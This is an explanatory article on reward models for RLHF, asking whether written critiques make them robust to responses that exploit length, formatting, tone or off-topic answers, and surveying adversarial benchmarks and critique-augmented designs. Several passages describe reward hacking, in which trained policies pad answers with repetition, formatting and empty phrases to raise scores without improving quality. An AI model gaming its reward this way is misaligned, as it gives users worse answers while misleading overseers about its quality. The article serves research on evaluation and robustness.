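# Do written critiques make reward models more robust to responses that exploit superficial features?

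## What are reward models, critiques and superficial features?

A reward model is a language model trained on human preferences to score how well a response answers a prompt. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can compare two answers and choose one. Developers then train another language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

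A reward model's score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement. Length, a warm tone and tidy lists often accompany good answers, but bad answers can have them too, and a reward model may score these superficial features instead of the quality of the answer. One proposed remedy is to give the reward model a short written critique of each response. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) reported in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that, as the training set grew, accuracy on deliberately misleading test pairs dropped less with critiques than without them.

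### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of them labelled "better". Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The better response suggests a polite acknowledgement and a reasonable explanation. The worse one tells the student to say they were busy, and that professors have to deal with it.

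Most real pairs are much closer than that. In the data that Ye and colleagues used, one annotator labelled each pair and also rated how much better the preferred response was. The rating was "slightly better" for 86.6% of pairs and "significantly better" for 0.8%. One pair consists of two fairly similar poems about the ocean, and the label records which poem the annotator preferred but not why.

To build a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next piece of text, with a layer that produces a single score. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y⁺ for the better response and y⁻ for the worse one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that an annotator prefers y⁺:

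P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The formula describes an annotator who perceives the value of each response with some random noise and picks whichever response seems better. It follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice. Such an annotator will sometimes choose the worse response, most often when the two are close in value.

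Training adjusts the model's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If the better response in a pair scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1.5, σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, and the loss is about 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The wrongly ordered pair also produces a larger correction, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size 1 − σ(difference), which is about 0.82 for that pair and 0.18 for the correctly ordered one.

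Ye and colleagues modified this loss slightly by subtracting a margin from the score difference before applying σ. They used a larger margin when the annotator saw a clearer gap between the responses. With a margin of 1, the correctly ordered pair above has a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning in isolation. The loss also doesn't account for why a response was preferred, so a model can lower it by using any property of the text that helps predict the label, whether factual correctness or the presence of bullet points.

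### Measuring a reward model

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50% on average. On a test of 456 pairs, guessing would score between roughly 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so a result a few points from 50% could be due to chance. A result far below 50% means the model systematically gives the worse response the higher score. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%.

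A reward model can improve its loss on a test set without improving its accuracy, because accuracy counts only whether each pair is ordered correctly. For example, a model that scores the preferred response 2.0 and the other 0.5 gets the pair right, and so does one that scores them 0.51 and 0.50, but the loss is 0.20 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Some studies of training-set size report loss and others report accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly.

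### How the scores steer a policy

The policy is the model that developers train, or sample from, to get high scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training update makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally also penalize the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that doesn't change the policy's weights. Developers sample N responses to a prompt, score them all with the reward model, and keep the one with the highest score.

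For the standard penalised objective, Zeng and colleagues derive the exact effect of a scoring error on the ideal policy. That policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5 and the reward model overrates one response by a single point, the odds of that response against any correctly scored alternative are e², or about 7.4, times what they would be with a correct score. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the exponential explains why modest errors in a reward model can become conspicuous patterns in a policy's responses.

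Reward hacking means gaining reward without gaining the quality the reward was meant to measure. Length is a familiar example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies that pad their text with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases, because longer responses reliably score higher whether or not they are more helpful or accurate. Lambert uses the related term over-optimisation for the typical course of such a training run, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines.

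### A polished answer and a plain one

Suppose a user asks for a vegetarian dinner that needs no oven. One response is "Fry chickpeas with garlic and spinach, and serve them on rice." The other is a recipe for roasted vegetable lasagne, which doesn't meet the request because it has to bake for forty minutes. The lasagne response has a friendly greeting and sign-off, a bold title, bulleted ingredients and numbered steps.

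The first response does what the user asked and the second does not. The greeting, the bullets and the bold title are superficial features, which are properties that can be mistaken for quality. A pair is adversarial if someone built or selected the worse response to look better on the surface. The example follows the pattern of LLMBar (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*), which tests whether evaluators prefer the response that follows the instruction. Zeng, Yu and colleagues wrote or collected wrong answers with, for instance, a more polished tone or a better format.

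The most likely reason a reward model would give the lasagne the higher score is its training labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used preference dataset. When only one response had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward models also learn to treat length as a sign of quality because longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones.

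The Bradley–Terry loss turns such an imbalance into a difference in reward. A reward model whose only input was whether a response is structured would minimise its loss on those pairs by scoring structured responses higher by log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. A real reward model also receives the content, and much of that 0.64 may reflect real merit, since careful writers also tend to format well. But ordinary data probably contain few pairs in which a well-formatted answer ignores the request and a plain one follows it, and those are the pairs that would train the model to separate presentation from substance.

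Reward models seem to favour superficial features more than their annotators did. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and collected fresh human judgements. On average, the amount of the feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Structure was something of an exception, because people liked the structured versions too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and for vagueness. A reward model that gives some credit for good formatting is therefore not necessarily broken, but the credit becomes a problem when it outweighs a failure to do the task.

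The bias can also favour the plainer response. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using concise and wordy versions of the correct answers. An older model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, favoured concision instead and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one.

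### What a critique could add

A critique is a short written assessment of a response's merits and faults, written by a model called the critic. Ye and colleagues asked their critics for a short, specific paragraph that considered whether the response closely answered the request and was factually correct. The critic saw only one response from each pair at a time. For a prompt asking for uses of a paperclip, GPT-4 Turbo wrote that the suggestions were accurate but limited to common uses, and that the response had missed resetting electronic devices.

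A good critique of the lasagne recipe might read, "The recipe is clear and well organised, but the dish bakes for forty minutes and the user asked for something that needs no oven." In a critique-augmented reward model, of which there are several designs, the score depends on the critique as well as the prompt and response, so the model can use this explicit description of the fault. Without the critique, the model has to connect "no oven" in the prompt with "bake" in step five and give that one mismatch more weight than several hundred words of pleasant formatting, all while computing a single number.

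Critiques may also help during training. Responses ignore instructions in many different ways, so an ordinary reward model is trained on thousands of unrelated failures. Critiques describe many of these failures in similar terms. "The user asked for something else" can appear under a recipe, a poem or a piece of code, and a phrase that recurs across losing responses is easy for a reward model to learn. Ye and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that the step-by-step structure of critiques gives the reward model extra context for its score.

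This assumes that the critic notices the oven. The critic is also a language model, so the same superficial features can sway it. A critique that praises the lasagne response as thorough and inviting would make the reward model more likely to choose the wrong response in the pair.

### The question, and three claims inside it

Ye and colleagues trained reward models on ordinary preference pairs, taken from chatbot conversations that nobody designed to mislead. They prepared sets of 5,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 pairs, and for each size they trained one model with critiques and one without. They measured accuracy on separate adversarial pairs in the 456-pair Chat Hard part of RewardBench, the benchmark that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. The comparison is meant to show how accuracy on these pairs changes as the ordinary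 training data increase, and whether critiques keep it from falling.

"Critiques make reward models more robust" can mean at least three things here, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

**Critiques raise accuracy** at a given training set size if the reward model with critiques gets more adversarial pairs right than the one without, for example 75% instead of 70%.

**Critiques slow a decline.** This claim is about how accuracy changes as the training data grow. It requires the difference between the two models (accuracy with critiques minus accuracy without) to shift in favour of critiques. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more data take the model with critiques from 75% to 65% and the model without from 70% to 60%. Critiques raise accuracy at both data sizes, but they don't slow the decline, because both models lose ten points. If the first model instead goes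 from 62% to 60% and the second from 72% to 64%, the decline is much slower with critiques, even though the model that has them is less accurate at both sizes. The claim also requires accuracy to decline without critiques, which may not happen. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained ordinary reward models on up to about 15 million pairs from a public forum and found that their loss (lower is better) fell steadily on adversarial pairs, including LLMBar's.

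**Critiques resist a policy that searches for weaknesses.** A benchmark's pairs are written or chosen in advance, without reference to the reward model being tested, and each pair probes a weakness that somebody thought of. A policy in training instead produces new responses, has the reward model score them, and shifts towards whatever scored well, including errors that no benchmark covers. Best-of-N does the same on a smaller scale, since choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates also favours those the reward model overrates. A critique-augmented reward model adds another target, because a response that draws undeserved praise from the critic may score well too.

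High accuracy on fixed pairs is only weak evidence that a reward model will behave well under this kind of search. Malik and colleagues found that the best reward model for RLHF depends on the training setup. The trained policy could be significantly worse when it and the reward model descended from different base models, so choosing the top scorer on a benchmark did not ensure a good result. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on the assumption that it correlates with better trained policies, and they state that they did not optimise any policy against their critique-augmented reward models. Their experiment can therefore provide evidence about the first two claims, but it does not test the third.

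## Which superficial features do adversarial benchmarks use to mislead evaluators?

In an adversarial pair, the worse response contains a fault, such as the oven in the lasagne recipe, and appealing features, such as the friendly tone and the numbered steps. Benchmarks combine different faults with different appealing features. A few vary the two separately, so evaluators can tell from a low score whether a reward model missed the fault or gave too much credit to the appealing features. Most don't, including LLMBar, which supplies most of the pairs in Chat Hard.

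### LLMBar's four methods

Zeng, Yu and colleagues built LLMBar because earlier tests of LLM evaluators (language models that judge responses) relied on partly subjective labels. Human annotators agreed on only 66% of pairs in one popular dataset and 63% in another, when guessing would give 50%. In one pair that the researchers threw out, the instruction was to write any yes-or-no question. One response was a question about having lunch, the other was about attending a meeting, and the dataset labeled the lunch question as better.

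LLMBar contains 100 "natural" pairs, which the researchers took from existing datasets and edited until one response was objectively better. It also contains 319 adversarial pairs, which they made in four ways.

The largest adversarial subset, Neighbor (134 pairs), uses a good answer to the wrong question. Given an instruction I from a dataset D, a search finds the instruction I′ in the same dataset that is most similar to I without being too similar:

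I′ = argmax sim(I, I″), where I″ ranges over the instructions in D with sim(I, I″) < ε.

Here sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each instruction means. The threshold ε excludes near-duplicates of I, because a good answer to one would also be a good answer to I.

A fairly weak model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, then answers I. The wrong response is the dataset's own answer to I′, which came from a stronger model or, in one dataset, from a person. The method depends on this difference in strength, which makes the wrong response more fluent and detailed, so an evaluator that relies on those features will choose it. If the same model had written both responses, they would be about equally fluent and differ in little except topic.

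One real pair starts with a request to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The wrong response is the answer to a neighbouring instruction, which asked how to calculate a cube's surface area in general. It explains the method in two full sentences and gives the formula 6s², but never works out the number. The correct response is "96", with which the researchers replaced the weak model's answer of "144". An evaluator has to prefer this bare number to a fluent explanation to get the pair right.

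For GPTInst (92 pairs), GPT-4 writes the altered instruction and ChatGPT answers it. GPT-4 usually swaps a phrase for a related one, so these pairs are less varied than those in Neighbor. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong response explains the usual idiom, "bigger fish to fry".

For GPTOut (47 pairs), the researchers told GPT-4 to write a response that looks right but is unhelpful, without using a second instruction. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously wrong, and some labels in the remaining pairs are debatable. For example, when a user asks for a nickname, the "better" response first asks for an interesting fact about the user, while the "worse" one jokingly offers "Nickname", which some people would surely prefer.

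The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs, the Manual subset, themselves. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right response is one sentence saying that there was an independence referendum. The wrong one is a long paragraph about Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that never mentions the vote.

Four ChatGPT-based evaluators then judged every candidate pair twice, once in each order, because evaluators often favour a response for its position. If five or more of the eight verdicts favoured the right response, the researchers discarded the pair as too easy. They read all the remaining pairs and corrected or removed those with doubtful labels. As a check, they gave each of 80 pairs to two team members who had not worked on the selection. The two agreed on 75 of them (94%).

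The filter partly explains ChatGPT's low score. With a simple prompt, it got 32.0% of the adversarial pairs right, averaged over the four subsets. GPT-4 got 73.1%, or 82.8% with the most effective combination of prompts. The results for reward models are more informative, since none were used in the filtering. Zeng, Yu and colleagues tested two, which scored 31.1% and 38.0%, so both systematically favoured the wrong response. On the natural pairs, they scored 68% and 70%. The Neighbor and GPTInst subsets lowered their adversarial averages the most. The first model got only 17.9% of the Neighbor pairs right but 59.6% of the GPTOut pairs, where the wrong response at least addresses the user's request.

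### What Chat Hard contains

Only 319 of the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, or 70%, are adversarial. The set contains all 419 LLMBar pairs, including the 100 natural ones. According to Lambert and colleagues' breakdown, the other 37 pairs come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions for which a language model rated responses out of ten. In these pairs, the better response was rated 7 or 8 and the worse one 5 or 6.

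A reward model that got every adversarial pair in Chat Hard wrong would still score 30% if it got the other 137 pairs right. If it guessed on the adversarial pairs instead, it would score about 65%, which looks respectable. Of the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed in 2024, only one scored above 70% on Chat Hard, though nearly all scored above 90% on the ordinary Chat pairs. Changes in Chat Hard accuracy, like the declines that Ye and colleagues measured, may also come partly from pairs that nobody designed to mislead.

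Chat Hard also tests a narrower range of faults than its name suggests. Neighbor and GPTInst together account for 226 pairs, almost exactly half of the total, and the fault in both is an answer to a slightly different request. A reward model that learned to spot that fault would gain a lot on Chat Hard without getting any better at, say, catching false statements.

### Separating the features

LLMBar's wrong responses are often longer, more polished and more detailed at once, so an evaluator's failure could be due to any of these features. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the causes. They ran several LLM evaluators on existing tests, including LLMBar, and read through the errors. For each error, they guessed what had attracted the evaluator and tested the guess on more examples. Six explanations held up, and they assembled EvalBiasBench, a set of 80 pairs,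 to test them.

Two of the six are simple attractions. Evaluators favoured longer responses, and they favoured concrete ones, with figures, citations or technical terms. The other four are particular ways of missing the task:

- The user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text, and the evaluator prefers an invented summary to a response that asks for the text.
- The user supplies a passage with a task, and the evaluator prefers a response that simply continues the passage.
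- The passage contains a question of its own, and the evaluator prefers a response that answers that question instead of the user's.
- The request differs slightly from something well known, and the evaluator prefers the well-known version, as with the fish idiom.

Park and colleagues found that accuracy on LLMBar fell once the wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one. To keep length from interfering with the other five types, they kept the wrong response less than twice as long as the right one in every pair outside the length group.

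Four existing reward models got between 12% and 47% of the length pairs right, but between 57% and 100% of the concreteness pairs. GPT-4o got 91% of the length pairs right but only half of the missing-text pairs. The samples are tiny. With only 17 length pairs, a single pair moves a reward model's score by six points, and the ranking of the six types could easily change with more data.

The same researchers also produced OffsetBias, a much larger set of 8,504 pairs intended as training data to counteract these biases. Some of its wrong responses come from a procedure like GPTInst's, in which GPT-4 answers an altered instruction. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a specific kind of error, such as a false fact, a missing part or irrelevant material. Wang and colleagues later used OffsetBias as one of their three adversarial test sets, along with LLMBar and the chat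 part of RM-Bench.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) most cleanly separates a response's errors from its superficial appeal. GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong responses in about 79% of its 1,327 pairs, so differences in writer quality usually reveal little about which response is correct. In the chat pairs, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert a factual error into the wrong response. For example, one correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response that ended with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. Safety pairs test whether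 a reward model prefers refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. GPT-4o wrote all but the harmful responses, which came from an uncensored model.

Each response then appears in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is "normal" when both responses have the same style, "easy" when the right response has the richer style, and "hard" when the wrong one does. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this difference as a style bias that either agrees with correctness or conflicts with it. In the chat pairs, a short correct response averages 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a formatted wrong one averages 489.

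The best reward model of the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, got 89.0% of easy comparisons right, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics it got only 28.4% right. Since the underlying answers are the same in all three groups, most of the drop from 75% to 47% must come from style. A little may come from the short versions, which are summaries and could lose some of the evidence for or against an answer. The model also misjudged a quarter of the normal pairs, where style didn't favor the wrong answer.

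SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, on the same list, had the opposite pattern. It scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it apparently favoured the plainer response. On the hard score alone, it would have ranked first for robustness to style despite this bias.

### Changes that should not matter

A reward model may also respond to properties that nobody would mistake for quality. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from RewardBench in 28 ways that preserve their meaning, or at least which response is better. Some alterations are mechanical, such as adding ten quotation marks around each text or extra spaces around punctuation. Others imitate noise from ordinary use, including typos, paraphrases and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A few are specific to a subject, such as a Python test that adds the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct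 program and "# good" after every line of the faulty one, which doesn't change what either program does.

Most of these alterations change both responses in the same way, so they don't favor the worse one, and the pairs aren't adversarial in the usual sense. A reward model that responded only to content would still rank the responses the same way. But accuracy fell for all ten leading models that Wu and colleagues tested, in many cases to below 50%. They also trained an ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on Chat Hard pairs fell from 70.6% to an average of 54.1% after the alterations. Paraphrasing alone lowered its accuracy by 6.6 points.

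In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the format of the final answer reveals which solution is correct. Every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, so some of its original accuracy came from recognising the box. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) adds that this flaw favours reward models trained on preferences from GPT-4.

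The table sorts the features by kind. "Focus" and "Factuality" are parts of RewardBench 2.

| Feature | How it appears | Where benchmarks test it |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and fluency | The worse response is more polished or engaging | LLMBar |
| Length | The worse response is much longer | EvalBiasBench, RM-Bench |
| Formatting | The worse response has headings, bold text or lists | RM-Bench |
| Concrete detail | The worse response has figures, citations or technical terms | EvalBiasBench |
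| Nearby topic | The worse response answers a slightly different request | LLMBar, EvalBiasBench, OffsetBias, Focus |
| Confident factual error | The worse response states something false in the same tone as the truth | RM-Bench, OffsetBias, Factuality |
| Irrelevant changes | The prompt or the responses contain typos, new wording or odd punctuation | reWordBench |

Tone, length, formatting and detail make a response more appealing, while a factual error makes it wrong. A response about a nearby topic is also wrong, but it looks relevant because it shares most of its vocabulary with the prompt. Written critiques would probably help more with off-topic responses than with factual errors, because a critic can point out in a sentence that a response answers the wrong question, but it can flag "entanglement" as an error only if it knows the physics.

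### How hard the tests are now

The best reward models now usually catch the nearby-topic fault. Malik and colleagues included a modern version of it in RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts in six parts, mostly unreleased questions from real users. The Focus part (495 prompts) follows LLMBar's approach, in which a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt to produce three off-topic responses, and the reward model must pick the one genuine answer. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model from 2025, does so 98.4% of the time. It still led the overall RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues studied it in 2026. General-purpose models used as evaluators scored lower: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.5% and Claude Opus 4 scored 86.2%.

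Focus is probably easier than LLMBar because Malik and colleagues did not remove prompts that evaluators already got right. They also checked the method by hand, but not every example.

A reward model that almost always notices when a response is off topic can still miss that it broke an explicit rule. To test precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u", and used a program to check which responses obeyed it. The same Skywork model picked the right response 66.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.9% for Claude Opus 4. Guessing would give 25%. On Factuality, which tests for hallucinations and other basic errors, the Skywork model scored 84.6%.

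Scores on RM-Bench have risen too. The best overall accuracy in 2024 was 70.1%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 82.6% for another 8-billion-parameter model in the same series. That figure averages the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from resisting style.

Success on one benchmark transfers poorly to another. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models on both Chat Hard and RM-Bench. On Chat Hard, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 91.4% and the scalar reward model InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 76.5%. On RM-Bench, InternLM2 was slightly ahead, with 68.3% against 67.3%. Similarly, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found across 31 reward models that as overall RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to above 90%, results on seven newer benchmarks sometimes improved,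 sometimes got worse and sometimes did not change.

Small evaluators still misjudge many of the original pairs. In *VERA* (2026), newly trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 65.0% and 70.2% on LLMBar's adversarial subsets, less than GPT-4 scored with a simple prompt in 2023. Chen and colleagues compared generative reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which scored between 60.5% and 84.8% on Chat Hard, while GPT-4o scored 76.1%. The general-purpose models in both comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

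### Old filters and fixed pairs

LLMBar's filter kept the pairs that misled ChatGPT in 2023. These pairs may not mislead other evaluators, and GPT-4's much higher score suggests that many of them don't. Park and colleagues similarly note that the six biases they study depend on the model and seem weaker in advanced ones. A newer reward model that does well on LLMBar's pairs may be robust in general, or it may just have different weaknesses from ChatGPT's.

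A preference for short responses is one such weakness. In the cube and Catalonia pairs, the right response is very short and the wrong one is long, so a reward model that simply favoured short responses would get both pairs right without detecting either fault. This is a realistic concern because Fein and colleagues found that several newer models prefer concise answers. RM-Bench can expose the problem if its easy and hard scores are reported side by side, as they were for SOLAR. Chat Hard doesn't allow this comparison because it reports a single accuracy.

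The pairs in a benchmark are also fixed, while developers can train on new pairs made by the same method. When Park and colleagues added OffsetBias to an LLM evaluator's training data, its accuracy rose from 73% to 92% on GPTInst, the LLMBar subset whose method they had borrowed, but only from 60% to 61% on GPTOut. When they used the data to update a reward model, its Chat Hard score rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, but its score on the EvalBiasBench pairs about familiar knowledge fell from 92% to 58%. There are only 12 of those pairs, so the drop could be partly noise. Still, the gain on Chat Hard did not mean that the reward model had become more robust in every respect.

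A policy in training, by contrast, adapts to the reward model. The alterations in reWordBench pushed the accuracy of leading reward models below chance, even though people designed the alterations by hand without reference to any particular model. Wu and colleagues expect that alterations learned against a specific reward model would lower its accuracy further.

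## How is a critique built into a reward model?

A critique-augmented reward model needs a critic to write the critique and a second component to turn it into a score. The designs differ mostly in whether and how the critic is trained. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues prompted existing chat models to write critiques, without training them further. Later designs train the critic to imitate a stronger model, to agree with the preference labels, or to write the critiques that most help the scorer.

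### An outside critic

Ye and colleagues kept the ordinary training method and changed only the text that the reward model reads:

1. The critic writes a separate paragraph about each response. It never sees the preference label, so it can't simply praise whichever response the annotator chose.
2. Each critique goes after its response, with a short line in between to explain what the added text is.
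3. A scalar reward model trains on these longer texts. Training adjusts all of its weights, including those of the scalar head, the final layer that outputs the score.

The loss is the ranking loss with a margin m, as before:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺ : c⁺) − r(x, y⁻ : c⁻) − m).

Here c⁺ and c⁻ are the critiques of the better and the worse response, and the colon means that one text follows the other. Removing c⁺ and c⁻ gives the loss for the comparison model without critiques. A misleading critique raises the loss, but training updates only the reward model, so the critic will make the same mistake again.

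The critic also has to run at scoring time, because a new response arrives without a critique. Ye and colleagues always used the same critic for the training and test data. This matters because some critics are harsher than others. Command R+'s critique described the paperclip suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo had criticised as "creative and practical". A reward model trained on Command R+'s critiques learns how well that critic's praise predicts a good response, and it would probably score responses lower if it were given GPT-4 Turbo's harsher critiques instead.

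### One pair from start to finish

In the earlier example, a user wants a vegetarian dinner that needs no oven, and the two responses are a plain one about chickpeas and a polished lasagne recipe. All numbers here are invented.

Without critiques, a scalar reward model scores the chickpeas 0.3 and the lasagne 1.2. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference of −0.9 into a probability of σ(−0.9), or 29%, that an annotator would prefer the chickpeas.

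With critiques, the critic first reads the request and the chickpea response. It writes, "This is a vegetarian dish for the hob, as requested, but it gives no quantities or cooking times." Then it reads the request again with the lasagne response and writes, "The layout is clear and the tone is friendly, but this dish needs an oven, which the user has ruled out." The reward model reads each response with its critique and outputs 0.8 for the chickpeas and −0.4 for the lasagne. The probability is now σ(1.2), or 77%.

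Both critiques contain a complaint, and neither mentions the other response. The reward model must already have learned from its training pairs that ignoring a condition is worse than leaving out quantities.

A simpler method is to ask the critic for a score. Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score responses from 0 to 10. On difficult reasoning pairs, it often gave both responses the same score, which doesn't count as a correct choice. A scalar head can output any number, so ties are rare.

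### A reward model that writes its own critiques

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combines the critic and the scorer in one network, called CLoud. The network keeps the layer that predicts text and adds a scalar head beside it, so it can write a critique and then score the response.

Their training data came almost entirely from language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct chose the better one and wrote a detailed critique of each, under instructions to identify good and bad parts, not to worry about politeness and not to give a score. Training then had three steps:

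1. The base model learns to imitate the large model's critiques. The loss, L_SFT, is the negative log-probability of each token of the critique, given the prompt, the response and the critique so far.
2. The model writes its own critique of every response in the dataset, and these replace the large model's critiques.
3. The researchers add the scalar head and train the whole network on the new critiques, with the joint loss L = L_RM + λ · L_SFT. L_RM is the ranking loss without a margin, and λ sets the weight of critique writing.

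Step 2 replaces the large model's critiques with the smaller model's, even though these are probably worse, because they are the only critiques the scalar head will have at scoring time. A head trained on the large model's critiques would learn to rely on critiques more than the quality of the smaller model's warrants. Ankner and colleagues trained such a version for comparison, and its average accuracy was lower.

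The second term of the joint loss continues to train the model to write critiques while it learns to score responses. Without this term, training could make the critiques worse, and the score depends on them. Ankner and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.75 to 1.25 and chose 1.25 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

After training, CLoud runs without the 405-billion-parameter model. It takes a prompt and one response, writes a critique, and outputs a score. It can also write several critiques of the same response and average the resulting scores, which takes several times as much compute.

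The score can disagree with the critique. In one example, the task is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, and the wrong response gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model accepted −1 as the only valid solution in its critique, but still scored the right response higher (0.0027) than the wrong one (−0.0149). The scalar head takes both the response and the critique as input, so it may have used information in the response that the critique missed. The ranking may also have been correct by chance, since a gap that small corresponds to a preference probability of only 50.4%.

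### Critiques without a stronger teacher

CLoud needs a stronger model to imitate, which the developers of the strongest models don't have. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the preference labels to select from the model's own critiques. Its method, Critic-RM, starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and has four steps.

The model samples ten critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. The instructions depend on the task. In mathematics, for example, the model solves the problem before it judges the response.

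**Filtering.** Yu and colleagues average the ten scores for each response and keep the pair only if the preferred response has the higher average. If the chickpeas averaged 6.5 and the lasagne 8.2, they would drop the pair. This removes critiques that praise the wrong response, but it also removes pairs on which polish misled the model, even though the model could learn the most about superficial features from those pairs. Still, they found that skipping the filter hurt accuracy, especially on Chat Hard.

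Refinement has two versions. In the first, the model reads all ten critiques and writes summaries, which should keep the recurring points and drop the occasional mistake. In the second, the model rates each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers keep the two with the highest ratings.

**Joint training.** The model learns to write the refined critiques and to score responses with them. The loss is

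L = λ(t) · L_critique + (1 − λ(t)) · L_reward,

where λ(t) changes during training. In the first pass through the data, λ is 1, so the model only practises writing. In the second pass, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, and the weight on scoring rises from 0 to 0.9. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because critique writing benefits from many varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit if they see the same preference pairs more than once.

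Critic-RM uses the scores from 1 to 10 only to filter the data. At scoring time, it writes a critique of one response and then outputs a number from its scalar head, as CLoud does.

### Training on the verdict

A generative reward model writes its assessment and verdict as a single text and has no scalar head. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a family of such models, which read a prompt and two responses together. For a chat request, the model writes a list of weighted criteria, compares the responses on each, and ends with "A" or "B". For a request that requires reasoning, it first works out its own answer and then checks both responses against that answer.

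RM-R1 first learns to reproduce judgments that a stronger model, such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote to justify the labelled choice. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as the policy. RM-R1 writes several judgments of the same pair, and each earns +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. An update then makes the judgments that score above the group's average more likely. If six out of eight are right, the average is 0.5, so the right ones are 0.5 above it and the wrong ones 1.5 below.

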